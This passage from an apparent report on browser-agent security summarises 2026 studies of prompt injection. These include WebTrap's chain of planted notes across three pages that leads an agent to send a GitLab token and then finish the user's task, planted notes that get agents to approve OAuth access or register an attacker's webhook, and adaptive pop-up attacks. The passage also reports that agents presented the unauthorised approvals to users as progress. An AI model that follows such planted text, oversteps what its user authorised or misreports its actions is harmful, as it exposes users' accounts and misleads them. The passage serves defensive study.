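Without such limits, the outcome of an attack depends on the model and on the framework's ordinary design, such as how it captures pages and words its prompts. Three studies from 2026 help separate the effects of the two.

### An attack spread over three pages

Complicated attacks on an agent tend to fail either because a single planted instruction rarely carries the agent through many steps, or because the agent abandons the user's task and returns no answer, which the user may notice. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that avoids both problems by leading the agent through a series of short detours and then sending it back to finish the user's task.

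In one example, the user asks a question about dietary requests on a travel site. The attacker wants the agent to create an access token for the user's GitLab projects and send it to an outside address.

1. Text on the home page describes part of the site as out of date and directs the agent to another page. It doesn't mention GitLab.
2. Text on that page presents the token as a safety check that must come before the rest of the user's task. It directs the agent only to one more page, so there is still no harmful action to refuse.
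3. The last page has a link to GitLab. Text there directs the agent to create and send the token, return, and finish answering the user.

The agent follows two instructions consistent with the harmful request before it reaches that request, which then resembles the next step in a procedure.

The attacker can write on these three pages before the task starts and knows the general kind of task. The attacker doesn't know the user's exact request, the model, the framework or its defences, and can't test the attack on the agent first. However, Liu and colleagues placed the opening text on the page that the tasks visited most often, so the published rates leave out the chance that an agent never encounters that text.

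The main tests used the model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus on a simulated website, where the answer was 6, 8 or 10 links from the home page. On the longest tasks, the agent completed the whole WebTrap attack in 16 of 24 runs with GitLab goals and 14 of 18 with Reddit goals. The strongest single-page attack succeeded in 14 of the 24 GitLab runs, two fewer than WebTrap.

The larger difference was in how often the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task, in which case a user who looked only at the final answer would have had no reason for suspicion. Over 126 runs of the longest tasks, this happened in 47.6% of runs with WebTrap, compared with 17.5% for the best older attack.

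All three pages contributed to the result. On its own, the text on the last page worked in 25% of GitLab runs, and removing the text from any one page lowered the attack's success rate from 67% to 38% or less. The attack also succeeded more often on longer tasks, in 71.4% of ten-link tasks compared with 54.8% of six-link tasks.

The evidence for other models is weaker. The attack succeeded in 5 of 24 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4 of 24 with GPT-5.4 mini. The agent finished the user's task in only four runs with each model, so the evidence that an attacked agent can still return a normal-looking result is strong mainly for DeepSeek.

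A system prompt that warned against planted instructions reduced DeepSeek's 16 compromised runs to 7, and a filter that removed suspicious passages reduced them to 1. Liu and colleagues argue that effective defences make the agent less useful. On the website, the warning lowered the number of completed user tasks from 18 to 14, which is weak evidence for that claim. In a second environment, a simulated file system, the filter removed so much that the agent completed no tasks.

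### Approving access the user never mentioned

WebTrap's tests did not compare frameworks or use the interface of a live service. In June 2026, Hossen tested Browser Use 0.13.0 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The agent received pages as DOM text without screenshots and had at most 12 steps. It could visit only the sites in the test, in effect an allowlist, but the harm occurred on one of those sites.

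One scenario imitated OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether another application may access a user's account. The user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. A note on the page said an unfinished access review was holding up the export, and linked to the review. The agent followed the link and pressed "Approve access" for an application the user had never mentioned.

In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. A note in the guide gave an outside address for a webhook, a setting that makes a service send notices of account activity to a chosen address. The agent registered the address. On a real service, this would have sent the account's billing events to the attacker.

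The attacker in this study knew the framework, the model and any defence, and could write on one page. The attacker could also register an application with the service and start its access request, but could not change the user's task or the agent's prompt.

Without a defence, the agent completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs, making 53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations. The notes didn't have to tell the agent to ignore its task, because they appeared to help with it. When a user asks for the next steps in an export, removing an obstacle to the export seems useful. In the webhook scenario, the user had asked for setup work but had not chosen the address. In its final answers, the agent reported the approvals as progress.

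When Hossen ran the same tasks with harmless notes, the agent sent no such request in any of 92 runs. In the approval scenario, the harmless page also lacked the link to the review, which made a mistaken approval less likely. The 20 webhook runs are a fairer comparison because they kept the link to the settings page.

### What a prompt instruction achieved

Hossen then used the agent's prompt to instruct Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that page text was untrusted. The agent still approved access in 7 of 10 attack runs, compared with 10 of 10 without the instruction. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance. The agent completed nine of ten further runs in which the user had asked for the approval.

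The same instruction seemed to work much better on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. That version marked the note as untrusted in the page's code, used the word "OAuth" and put the parties' roles in the addresses. These clues may have helped the model apply the rule, although Hossen didn't test them separately. A developer who tests a defence on pages with such labels could greatly overestimate how well it works.

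### How the check worked

The defence that stopped the attack was ordinary code in the service that received the request.

1. Before the agent loads any page, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorises. For an approval, the list names the application and the account. For a webhook, it contains the exact address. If the user asks only for a summary, the list is empty.
2. When the agent sends a request, the service compares it with the list. For an approval, it uses its own record of which application is asking for access to which account.
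3. If they don't match, the service rejects the request.

With this check, the agent followed the planted note in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every request. The agent often retried, sending 103 requests in total. The check allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had named it.

In another test, the user authorised access to one account while the page requested access to a similarly named one. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs. A check that compared only the application's name would have allowed Haiku's mistake.

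With the check in place, the attacker still influenced what the agent told the user. In 49 of the 53 approval attacks that the service blocked, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. A user who followed that advice would have granted the access themselves.

### How far these results generalise

Each scenario used a single attack note, so the result of 73 out of 73 shows how consistently the agents behaved on a few pages, not how often hostile pages succeed in general. In earlier tests on the labelled pages, Hossen tried a less direct note in small print, which worked in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with GPT-5.4.

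The test service ran on Hossen's own machine and treated every request as coming from a logged-in user. A real service might ask for the password again or require an administrator to approve sensitive access. Either could stop an agent that lacks the password or the approval. Hossen also didn't test screenshots, so an agent that receives an image of the approval screen might behave differently.

The check depends on a correct list. Hossen's program recognised only the two task wordings used in the tests, while users of a real product phrase requests in many ways. A vague request such as "complete any pending setup tasks" produces an empty list, so the service would reject a legitimate webhook address as well. The service must also detect when an agent is using the session and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't influence. A company that runs agents on its own applications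 can arrange both, but few outside services offer such a channel.

### Six framework set-ups and seven models

Hossen kept the framework fixed, whereas *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six framework set-ups, testing each with the same seven models. The set-ups were SeeAct, Agent-E, Skyvern 1.0, Skyvern 2.0, and Browser Use with and without screenshots. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and two sizes of the open-weight Qwen3-VL. The comparison did not include Stagehand or Playwright MCP.

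The 505 attack tasks fell into three types. In 160, the user asked for something harmful, such as posting abuse. In 158, a page contained planted instructions. In the other 187, a page had a deceptive design, such as a pop-up or an unnecessary request for a credit card number. Each framework ran with its recommended settings.

Wu and colleagues gave each agent a harmless version of every task, because an agent that can't operate a form can't leak anything through it either. They left a task out of the attack success rate if the agent failed both versions.

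| Agent | Harmful user requests | Planted instructions | Deceptive design | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 25.0% | 49.4% | 54.4% | 42.3% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 43.5% | 39.8% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| Browser Use, screenshots | 21.2% | 40.6% | 36.2% | 34.1% |
| Browser Use, text | 25.9% | 35.4% | 37.1% | 33.8% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 32.8% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 21.8% |
| Agent-E | 8.5% | 25.2% | 23.0% | 20.2% |
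| Claude Computer Use | 9.6% | 16.7% | 22.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 1.5% | 14.3% | 25.5% | 15.1% |

The six open-source rows are averages over the seven models. The two commercial agents used their own models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so their lower rates can't be credited to the framework alone.

Skyvern's two versions show that a more capable framework can be less safe. Version 2.0 completed the highest share of tasks in the study, consistent with its much better WebVoyager score. But planted instructions succeeded about five times as often against it as against version 1.0. Its planner and validator help the agent keep working until a task is finished. They may also help it finish the attacker's steps, though the study didn't isolate this cause.

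### How much came from the framework

In a rough calculation from the published success rates for the 42 combinations, the framework accounts for about 54% of the variation, the model for 27%, and particular pairings and chance for the remaining 19%. Wu and colleagues don't divide the variation into shares, but in their own regression, framework, model and pairing all have statistically significant effects, with p-values below 10⁻⁴⁵.

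How much the framework matters relative to the model depends on the kind of attack. The next table gives the range of average success rates across the six open-source set-ups and across the seven models.

| Attack | Lowest to highest framework | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful user requests | 8.5% to 43.5% | 3.3% to 57.9% |
| Planted instructions | 8.0% to 49.4% | 27.8% to 37.6% |
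| Deceptive design | 23.0% to 54.4% | 22.6% to 46.6% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework for harmful requests from the user, probably because developers have long trained models to refuse them. For planted instructions, the range across frameworks was about four times as wide. Claude Opus 4.5 complied with only 3.3% of harmful user requests but followed 36.0% of planted instructions, more than the smaller Qwen model did.

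The best framework also depended on the model. With GPT-4o, attacks of all types combined succeeded 57% of the time in Skyvern 2.0 and 16% in Agent-E. With Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was lowest in Skyvern 1.0, at 8%, and was 25% in Agent-E. Combining the framework and the model with the best averages therefore won't necessarily produce the safest agent.

All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, before the resistance training that led to the low injection rates laboratories reported in 2026. Among newer models, the choice of model could explain more of the variation.

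The framework can still make a large difference with newer models, however. *HarnessSafe* (2026), which tested coding agents rather than browser agents, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a safety score of 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI. That is a gap of 22.9 points, compared with a range of 22.7 to 58.7 across the models tested in Claude Code.

### Unsafe actions without an attacker's text

Some of the web tasks contained no planted instruction or persuasive text. For example, a course-selection form included a field for a credit card number, and the agent filled it in. In the planted-instruction group, SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50.0% of these plain tasks and 49.4% of the tasks with attack text. Text-only Browser Use took the unsafe action more often on the plain versions of the deceptive pages (41.3%) than on the deceptive pages themselves (36.3%).

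Attack text may sometimes alert a model to danger. A detector of injected text can't help with the plain versions, because they contain none. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to the framework, which has no step for checking whether the task requires a card number. This explanation is only partly convincing, since a model with better judgement could leave the field empty in the same framework.

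### Which design choices raised or lowered the risk

To find the causes, Wu and colleagues used logs to identify the stage at which each framework stopped attacks. They then changed individual features, keeping GPT-4o as the model, and tested the changes with 100 attacks from users and 100 from web pages. The percentages below are the shares of attacks stopped at the affected stage, out of those that reached it.

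| Change | Attacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E: use a less detailed prompt for interpreting the user's goal | User | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Browser Use with screenshots: remove warnings about risk | User | 73.9% | 43.5% |
| Agent-E: remove warnings about risk | User | 92.9% | 69.8% |
| Skyvern 1.0: remove the reminder of the user's goal | Web | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Agent-E: give the planner the user's original request | Web | 19.4% | 43.6% |
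| Agent-E: show the model every page element | Web | 56.9% | 50.7% |

These tests support their conclusions better than the comparisons between whole frameworks do. Reviewers for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy made this point in a note printed with the paper, saying that the findings on text or screenshots, on one planner or several, and on ways of carrying out actions rest only on observed differences.

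**Prompt layout** had the clearest effect on web attacks. Agent-E divides its work between several model calls. One call could summarise a planted instruction as part of the plan, and the next would treat it as legitimate. Giving the planner the user's own words let it compare them with the planted instruction, which more than doubled the share of attacks it stopped among those that reached it.

**Page capture** had a smaller effect than the overall figures suggest. Agent-E stopped 79% of web attacks at this stage, far more than any other set-up, but removing its filter lowered the share by only six points in the controlled test. Browser Use had almost the same overall attack success rate with screenshots as without them.

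Khodayari and colleagues ran a cleaner test of text formats, in which they varied only the format. Models followed fewer injections in accessibility snapshots than in plain text. The rate for HTML was as low as for snapshots, but 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Only 3.5% of the snapshot runs ended in errors, so their lower injection rate is more meaningful.

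Changing the format can also affect how well an agent does ordinary tasks. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that stronger models completed more tasks with HTML than with accessibility trees, while weaker models often completed fewer. HTML helped with sorting lists and reading charts but made form-filling worse. A developer who chooses a format for safety therefore has to test it on the agent's actual tasks.

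**Memory** may also be a risk, as one of Wu and colleagues' cases suggests, although they did not vary it in their tests. Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number. The agent first refused to enter one. It then failed to recognise that it had already submitted the form, tried repeatedly, and eventually treated the number as necessary, although the same warning was in the prompt throughout. In *HarnessSafe*, keeping planted content from persisting into later stages cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 2.5%, again with coding agents.

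**The action stage** stopped very little. Browser Use, Agent-E and Skyvern 1.0 use fixed rules to turn the model's choice into a click, and those rules stopped no attacks. SeeAct and Skyvern 2.0 use another model call, which stopped less than 5% of the web attacks that reached it. None of the five had a dedicated check on whether the user wanted the action. Hossen's service had one and rejected every unauthorised request, so the last step can be an effective place to stop an attack.

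### Is the risk in the model or the framework?

One result points to a limit on how much a framework's design matters. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-VL-8B in two very different agents. One was Browser Use 0.1.29, an older version than the one ARIMLABS audited. It gave the model a list of page elements along with a screenshot, while the other agent gave it only screenshots.

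The attacks were pop-ups that looked like requests to sign in, prove the visitor was human or allow notifications. Their buttons led to the attacker's page or downloaded a file. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 89.3% of runs in Browser Use and 92.0% in the screenshot agent. The group then tested about ten defences on each agent, letting the attacker revise the pop-up up to ten times. The attacks' average success rates in these tests were 92.0% in Browser Use and 91.9% in the screenshot agent.

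Page capture made almost no difference with a model this compliant. The defences were mostly detectors, warnings and a second model that judged each action. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their attacks, and it stopped all the original pop-ups. But it also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups in Browser Use, so it would have interrupted much legitimate work.

*Harness Matters* and this study can both be right. *Harness Matters* used fixed attacks, which a better prompt or filter may be enough to stop. An attacker who revises the text can get around many of those defences, especially if the model is weak. The large framework effect in *Harness Matters* is therefore good evidence that design matters against fixed attacks, but it doesn't show that any of the six set-ups would withstand a determined attacker.

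The model and the framework together determine how often a page misleads the agent. Whether a misled agent can do damage depends much more on what the surrounding software permits. Hossen's agents followed the planted note in every run, and the result changed only when the check was in place. *SPIDES* and SOPGuard also place their limits outside the model. A more resistant model still helps, because no set of checks covers every harmful action, but a developer shouldn't have to depend on the model's refusals to protect an account.

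### What a developer can change without changing models

The easiest improvements are to the prompts. A developer can include the user's original request in every model call that plans or chooses an action, and keep warnings against unnecessary logins and disclosures. The tests suggest that these changes stop a useful share of fixed attacks. But 7 of Hossen's 10 attacks succeeded, so these changes can't be the only protection for an action that gives away access.

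For those actions, the framework can compare the request with values fixed before the agent starts. A webhook request contains the complete address, so a company can compare it in its own proxy, a program that relays the browser's traffic, without the service's help. An approval request may refer to a record that only the service holds, so the proxy may not be able to check it. If an agent never needs to grant access to other applications, the company can block those approval requests.

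Limits on steps and retries would help with cases like the repeated job application. They might also expose some WebTrap-style attacks, because compromised runs on the long tasks averaged 16.6 steps, against 9.9 for unaffected runs. A limit alone would miss short attacks, since Hossen's agents needed no more than 12 steps.

The framework should also record which forms the agent submitted and which sites it visited, and show this record separately from the model's answer. A WebTrap victim may receive a correct answer about dietary requests, but the record would list the new GitLab token.

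## 2026: running browser agents as a product or service

The damage a misled agent can do also depends on where it runs and who holds its logins. A company can run the whole framework on its own machines, rent only the browser, rent the complete agent, or keep an agent running continuously on a small server, as with Browser Use Box.

| Arrangement | Browser | Logins | Logs | Model | Who could misuse the access |
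|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted library | Company's machine | Company's machine or password store | Company's machine | Outside provider or company's machine | Employees; anyone who breaks into the machine |
| Own agent, hosted browser | Provider's cloud | Company's store; saved cookies in provider's cloud | Both | Outside provider or company's machine | The same people, the provider's staff, and anyone who obtains the API key |
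| Hosted agent | Provider's cloud | Provider's cloud or a connected password vault | Provider's cloud | Chosen from the provider's list | Provider's staff; anyone who obtains the API key |
| Browser Use Box | Browser Use's cloud | Cookies in Browser Use's cloud; keys on the user's server | User's server and Telegram | Claude | Anyone who takes over the server or the user's Telegram account |

In all four arrangements, an attacker who can write on a page the agent reads may also be able to misuse its access.

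### Self-hosted libraries

When a company runs a library itself, it decides where passwords and logs go, but page content still goes to the model's provider unless the company also runs the model. Browser Use's *Secure Setup with Azure OpenAI* describes a stricter configuration, in which Microsoft's cloud hosts the model and keeps the data for 30 days, or not at all for customers in a special programme. The developer also sets an allowlist, disables the default browser extensions and filters secrets from the model's input.

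None of this is automatic. The example code in Browser Use's *Secure Setup* has an allowlist that includes `*google.com`, which may be too broad. If the framework treats the asterisk as an ordinary wildcard, the pattern matches Google Forms, where anyone can create a form to collect text, and `notgoogle.com`, which an attacker could own. A company should list exact hosts instead.

Self-hosting can be cheaper. Browser Use estimates a server cost of about $0.01 per browser-hour for a busy machine, compared with $0.06 for its hosted browsers. The estimate leaves out engineering time, and a company that self-hosts also has to install browser updates and clean up after each session.

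### Hosted browsers

With a hosted browser, the company's agent controls a browser on the provider's servers. Browserbase runs each browser in its own virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system, on a separate network behind a firewall. It destroys the machine after each session. A hostile page that breaks out of the browser should therefore be unable to reach the company's office network or another customer's session.

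Investors have put substantial money into such services. KERNEL (2026) announced a $60 million funding round in December, at a valuation of $600 million. By its own account, the company started in 2025, has 26 employees, and has created 200 million browsers for more than 4,000 customers. Dina (2026), in *KERNEL raises a $60M Series B at a $600M valuation*, points out that the customer praising KERNEL in the announcement is also one of the new investors.

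KERNEL's browsers keep agents logged in between tasks, help them get past bot blockers and let them pay through companies such as Stripe and Visa. Customers need these features for their work, but a misled agent can misuse them. A provider that keeps sessions for thousands of companies is also an attractive target for a break-in.

Browser Use sells both hosted browsers and complete hosted agents. In the 30 days to 16 October 2026, its agents made 1.6 million runs through the current interface, and 95.2% of them finished and returned a result. Some customers had turned on an automatic judge, which marked 64% of their 13,807 runs as successful. Browser Use warns that this isn't a success rate for all runs, because customers chose which ones to judge. Still, a run can end normally without having done the job, which matters to companies that leave agents unattended.

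### Browser Use Box

Browser Use Box is free software that keeps the coding agent Claude Code running on a rented server, which can cost as little as $5 a month. The user sends the agent tasks through Telegram. The agent runs commands on the server and controls a browser in Browser Use's cloud, where cookies persist between tasks.

According to Browser Use's installation guide for the Box, when the agent reaches a login page or a CAPTCHA, it sends the user a link to the live browser and waits. The user types the password, so the model doesn't need it. Once the user has logged in, the agent can use the account without asking again.

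One suggested task in Browser Use's documentation is to check Gmail every 30 minutes and draft replies. Such an agent would process new mail, including mail from strangers, while it has access to a logged-in browser and a command line. The server stores the browser's connection address in a file that the agent reads when it reconnects. In principle, text planted in an email could get the agent to send that address to an attacker, who could then control the logged-in browser.

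*Browser Use Box Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, gives the Box 2 out of 15 for its defences. It reports unrestricted command-line access, no approval step before actions, and logs that record only when services start and stop. These are serious concerns for a machine that runs all day.

The score is less convincing than the individual findings. Adversa AI counts the 2025 allowlist flaw against the Box, although that flaw was in the Python library and has long been fixed. The Box controls its browser through a different tool, Browser Harness, so updating the library, as Adversa AI advises, would do little for a Box user. Running the agent in a container and requiring approval for sensitive commands would help more.

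### Gaps in the defaults

The AI Agent Index entry on Browser Use is undated but belongs to the index's 2025 edition. Besides the missing approval requirement, it records that a sandbox is recommended but not required. It lists "None found" for safety evaluations, outside testing and known vulnerabilities.

The index's entry for Browser Use says "None found" for outside testing and vulnerabilities, although ARIMLABS published its audit and the allowlist flaw in May 2025. The entry links to the GitHub system through which Browser Use handles vulnerability reports. It also lists no benchmark results, although the company had publicised its WebVoyager score. "None found" describes only what the index's researchers found, so it isn't evidence that nobody had tested the software.

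The entry is more reliable on approvals and sandboxing, where it matches the library's documented design. Browser Use's hosted service is stricter about sandboxing. Unikraft, which supplies its virtual machines, quotes Zunic as saying "We need real sandboxing for every session". A developer who installs the free library has to arrange sandboxing separately.

By late 2026, Browser Use's cloud offered a new isolated browser for each run, lists of allowed and blocked sites, and a way for a person to take over for approvals and payments. Video recording was off by default. The company also has a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside firm checks whether a company followed its own security controls over several months. Browser Use's *SOC 2* names Accorp Partners as the auditor. Such an audit helps customers judge how a provider handles their data, but it doesn't measure how often a web page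 can mislead an agent.

### An agent that downloads supplier invoices

Suppose a company buys from fifty suppliers that each post invoices on their own website behind a login. The company uses a browser agent only to download new invoices into a folder.

1. An ordinary program starts the job and supplies one supplier's address. The agent can't choose the supplier.
2. The program opens a new browser that can reach only the hosts needed for that supplier's login and files.
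3. A fixed script logs in, using an account that can view invoices but not place orders. The model starts only after the password has gone.
4. The agent finds the new invoices and downloads them.
5. The program checks that the files are PDFs of a reasonable size, stores them, logs out and destroys the browser.

| Control | Harm it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account with few rights | Orders, new users and changed bank details | The agent can misuse anything the account can view |
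| Passwords the model never receives | Password theft through the model's output | The logged-in session |
| New isolated browser for each job | One supplier's page reaching another supplier's account | Planted text can still mislead the agent during the job |
| Restricted network access | Sending data to an attacker's server | Messages and uploads on the supplier's own site |
| No payments or messages | Direct fraud in the company's name | A person may later pay a forged invoice |
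| Logs without secrets | Undetected misuse; passwords leaking through logs | The log may reveal a theft only afterwards |
| A tested way to revoke access | Continued use of a stolen session | The attacker keeps anything already copied |

**A restricted account** is the most valuable control where the supplier offers one, because it limits what the agent can do even if an attacker controls the agent completely. Some suppliers will offer only one login, which can also place orders. The company then needs to block order requests in a proxy, much as ceLLMate does, or have a person handle that supplier.

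The agent needs a way to enter **passwords** without a person present. With 1Password for Claude, the agent requests access, the user approves it in a desktop app, and 1Password enters the password on the page. This keeps the password from the model and its provider, but it is a poor fit for an overnight job because someone has to approve the request. A login script suits the invoice agent better. The script should run in a separate process from the framework, because in Browser Use 1.0, Python code written by the model can read stored secrets.

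**A new browser** for every job costs little. Fifty five-minute jobs on each of 22 working days use about 92 browser-hours, or $5.50 a month at Browser Use's price, before traffic and model costs. But each new browser starts logged out, so suppliers may ask for a verification code more often. If the company saves cookies to avoid this, it should keep a separate browser profile for each supplier.

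**Network limits** are easy to get wrong with a hosted browser because traffic comes from two places. The browser contacts websites from the provider's cloud, while code written by the model may contact them from the company's server. A firewall on that server doesn't affect the browser's traffic. Browser Use lets customers route the browser through their own proxy, where they can restrict which hosts it can reach.

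**Payments** need a check outside the agent. Accounting staff should match each invoice to an order and check the bank account. The downloaded PDF is still untrusted. If a second model extracts the amount, it should have no tools, because text planted in the file could mislead it too. Comparing the downloads with expected deliveries would also catch an agent that wrongly reports no new invoices.

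**Logs** should record the supplier, the hosts visited, the forms submitted and the files downloaded. They should omit cookies and the last part of web addresses, which sometimes contains access tokens. Recording defaults differ between providers, so they need checking. Anchor Browser records every session unless the customer turns this off, and masks passwords and payment fields only on request. It keeps recordings for 45 days on its cheaper plans, according to its *Enterprise controls for browser automation*.

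**Revoking access** requires more than changing the password, because a stolen session or access token may still work afterwards. The company should stop the browser, delete its saved profile, end all sessions on the supplier's site and replace the API key. In Browser Use's cloud, the browser keeps running and incurring charges after the agent disconnects, so the program has to stop it explicitly.

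Browserless' *Browser Agent Security Risk* suggests a test the company can run before launch: put harmless hidden instructions on a page it controls and check whether the agent follows them. If it does, the test also shows whether the other controls work. Passing once is weak evidence that the agent would ignore instructions worded differently.

### Whether to block AI browsers

In December 2025 the advisory firm Gartner recommended that security chiefs block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger, 2025). Besides planted instructions, the scenarios in its report include wrong purchases, passwords lost to phishing sites, and employees who have the browser complete their security training (Infosecurity Magazine, *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*).

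Gartner was writing about browsers such as Comet and Atlas, which employees may use while logged in to many accounts. Its advice still looked sensible for that use in late 2026, after Zenity Labs' attack in August. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* is also cautious, recommending that users keep the agent off sensitive sites and consider a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts.

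A complete ban is difficult to enforce. Thurrott's *Gartner* notes that Microsoft's Edge already fits Gartner's definition of an AI browser and that Chrome is moving toward it. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile because similar AI features are already spread throughout companies' software. Browserless, which sells hosted browsers, argues that bans rarely last because employees adopt agents on their own and agent traffic looks like ordinary browsing. These are good reasons to offer employees an approved alternative, but they don't make an agent with access to a whole mailbox any safer.

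The invoice agent is much easier to justify because it uses one restricted account at a time, its work is easy to check, and a failed download does little harm. Browserless proposes allowing read-only tasks in isolated browsers, restricting work with sensitive data, and blocking unattended access to regulated systems. The invoice agent belongs in the first group only if its accounts are read-only. An agent that pays the invoices, or answers suppliers' emails unattended, should not be deployed until it has stronger controls, such as those in SPIDES or COBRA, because a single mistake could send money or private data to an attacker.

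In Alger's article, Lionel Litty, security chief at Menlo Security, similarly argues that caution is justified and calls for "hard guardrails", including limits on which sites the browser can reach. Menlo sells browser security, but the published attacks support this advice.

### Agents that disguise themselves

Many websites block automated visitors to prevent fraud, bulk copying and heavy traffic, so agent makers try to get past the blocks. Browser Use's hosted browsers vary the details that sites use to recognise a browser, such as its fonts and graphics. They also solve CAPTCHAs and can send traffic through home internet connections in more than 195 countries. The AI Agent Index found no way that Browser Use identifies its agents to websites.

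In Browser Use's own test on 100 sites that block bots, its hosted browsers got through on 90.5% of visits, compared with 3% for ordinary Chrome running without a visible window. The company picked sites where its browsers had previously succeeded and ordinary Chrome had failed, so the gap would be smaller on typical sites.

A fair argument for disguising the agent is that a customer who may log in and download an invoice by hand can reasonably expect to use a tool for it, and that blocking all automation stops that customer along with the fraudsters. But the disguise also weakens protections the customer needs. A supplier looks for unfamiliar devices and sudden changes of location to detect a stolen login, and it can't apply extra checks to an agent it can't recognise.

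The disguise could also get the agent locked out of an account. In a 40-minute test by Browser Use, two of five browsers switched to a different network address within the same country. A supplier could mistake such a switch for a hijacked session.

The legal conflict reached a US appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and Perplexity declined to label its agent in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 it won a temporary order against Perplexity's Comet agent.

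The appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September.

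The decision offers hosted browsers less protection because their providers' servers contact websites directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't go through the user's computer, though the court did not decide such a case. The court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under the two anti-hacking laws, so the lawsuit continues.

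Websites can still forbid agents in their terms of service. In an earlier dispute over automated copying, hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment in LinkedIn's favour after a court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Users may also face legal claims. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's (2026) article, in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now sue people who use Comet.

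For the invoice agent, the simplest solution is to ask each supplier for permission. The company can then use a fixed network address and identify the agent openly. A supplier that refuses may still be willing to send invoices by email or through an API, which would remove the need for a browser agent.

### Who is responsible when a free library fails

Browser Use is released under the MIT licence, which provides the library "as is" and excludes its developers' liability for damage. If a flaw in the library exposes a supplier account, the company that deployed it will usually bear the loss. A contract for a hosted service may give the company a claim against the provider, depending on its terms.

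The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts security duties on manufacturers of software and connected devices. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties, including secure default settings and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. The duties for free software depend on who supplies it.

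- People who publish code without making money from it have no duties as manufacturers.
- An open-source steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that provides lasting support for free software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. It needs a security policy and has to report some exploited flaws, but authorities can't fine it under the Act.
- A manufacturer that builds a free library into a commercial product has to check the library with due care and deal with its vulnerabilities in the product.

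Browser Use could count as a manufacturer even for its free library. The Act's introductory text treats software as commercial if its maker uses it as a platform to earn money from other services, and the library can connect to the company's paid cloud. It is debatable whether that connection is enough to make the library commercial. If it is, defaults such as making secrets available on every site would be hard to reconcile with a manufacturer's duty to supply secure default settings.

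A company that uses the invoice agent only internally isn't supplying a product, so it isn't a manufacturer under the Act. It would normally become one if it sold the agent to other businesses in the EU. Purely hosted services mostly fall outside the Act unless they are a necessary part of a product that the same manufacturer supplies.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, although a manufacturer that includes such software in its product can be liable for it. Only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not compensate a company that paid a forged invoice.

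### Whether the AI Act's model rules cover frameworks

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Browser Use's library prepares pages for a model and carries out the actions the model selects, but it is not itself a model. When a developer connects it to Claude or GPT, the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, fall on Anthropic or OpenAI. The Act's definitions therefore don't support the claim by the two ARIMLABS consultants in TechRadar that these duties would "almost certainly cover agent frameworks such as Browser Use".

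The consultants also listed post-market monitoring among these duties. The Act requires this monitoring from providers of high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends largely on a system's purpose. A browser agent that screens job applicants could fall into it, while one that only downloads invoices normally would not.

The claim could be partly right for BU 4.0, Browser Use's own model. The company also sells access to this model, which became the default for new US projects in November 2026. If Browser Use trained BU 4.0 itself, or substantially changed an existing model to make it, and offers it in the EU, the company could have duties as a model provider. European Commission guidelines suggest that a modification counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Browser Use's EU projects run by default on GPT-6 Luna,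 and OpenAI is the provider of that model.
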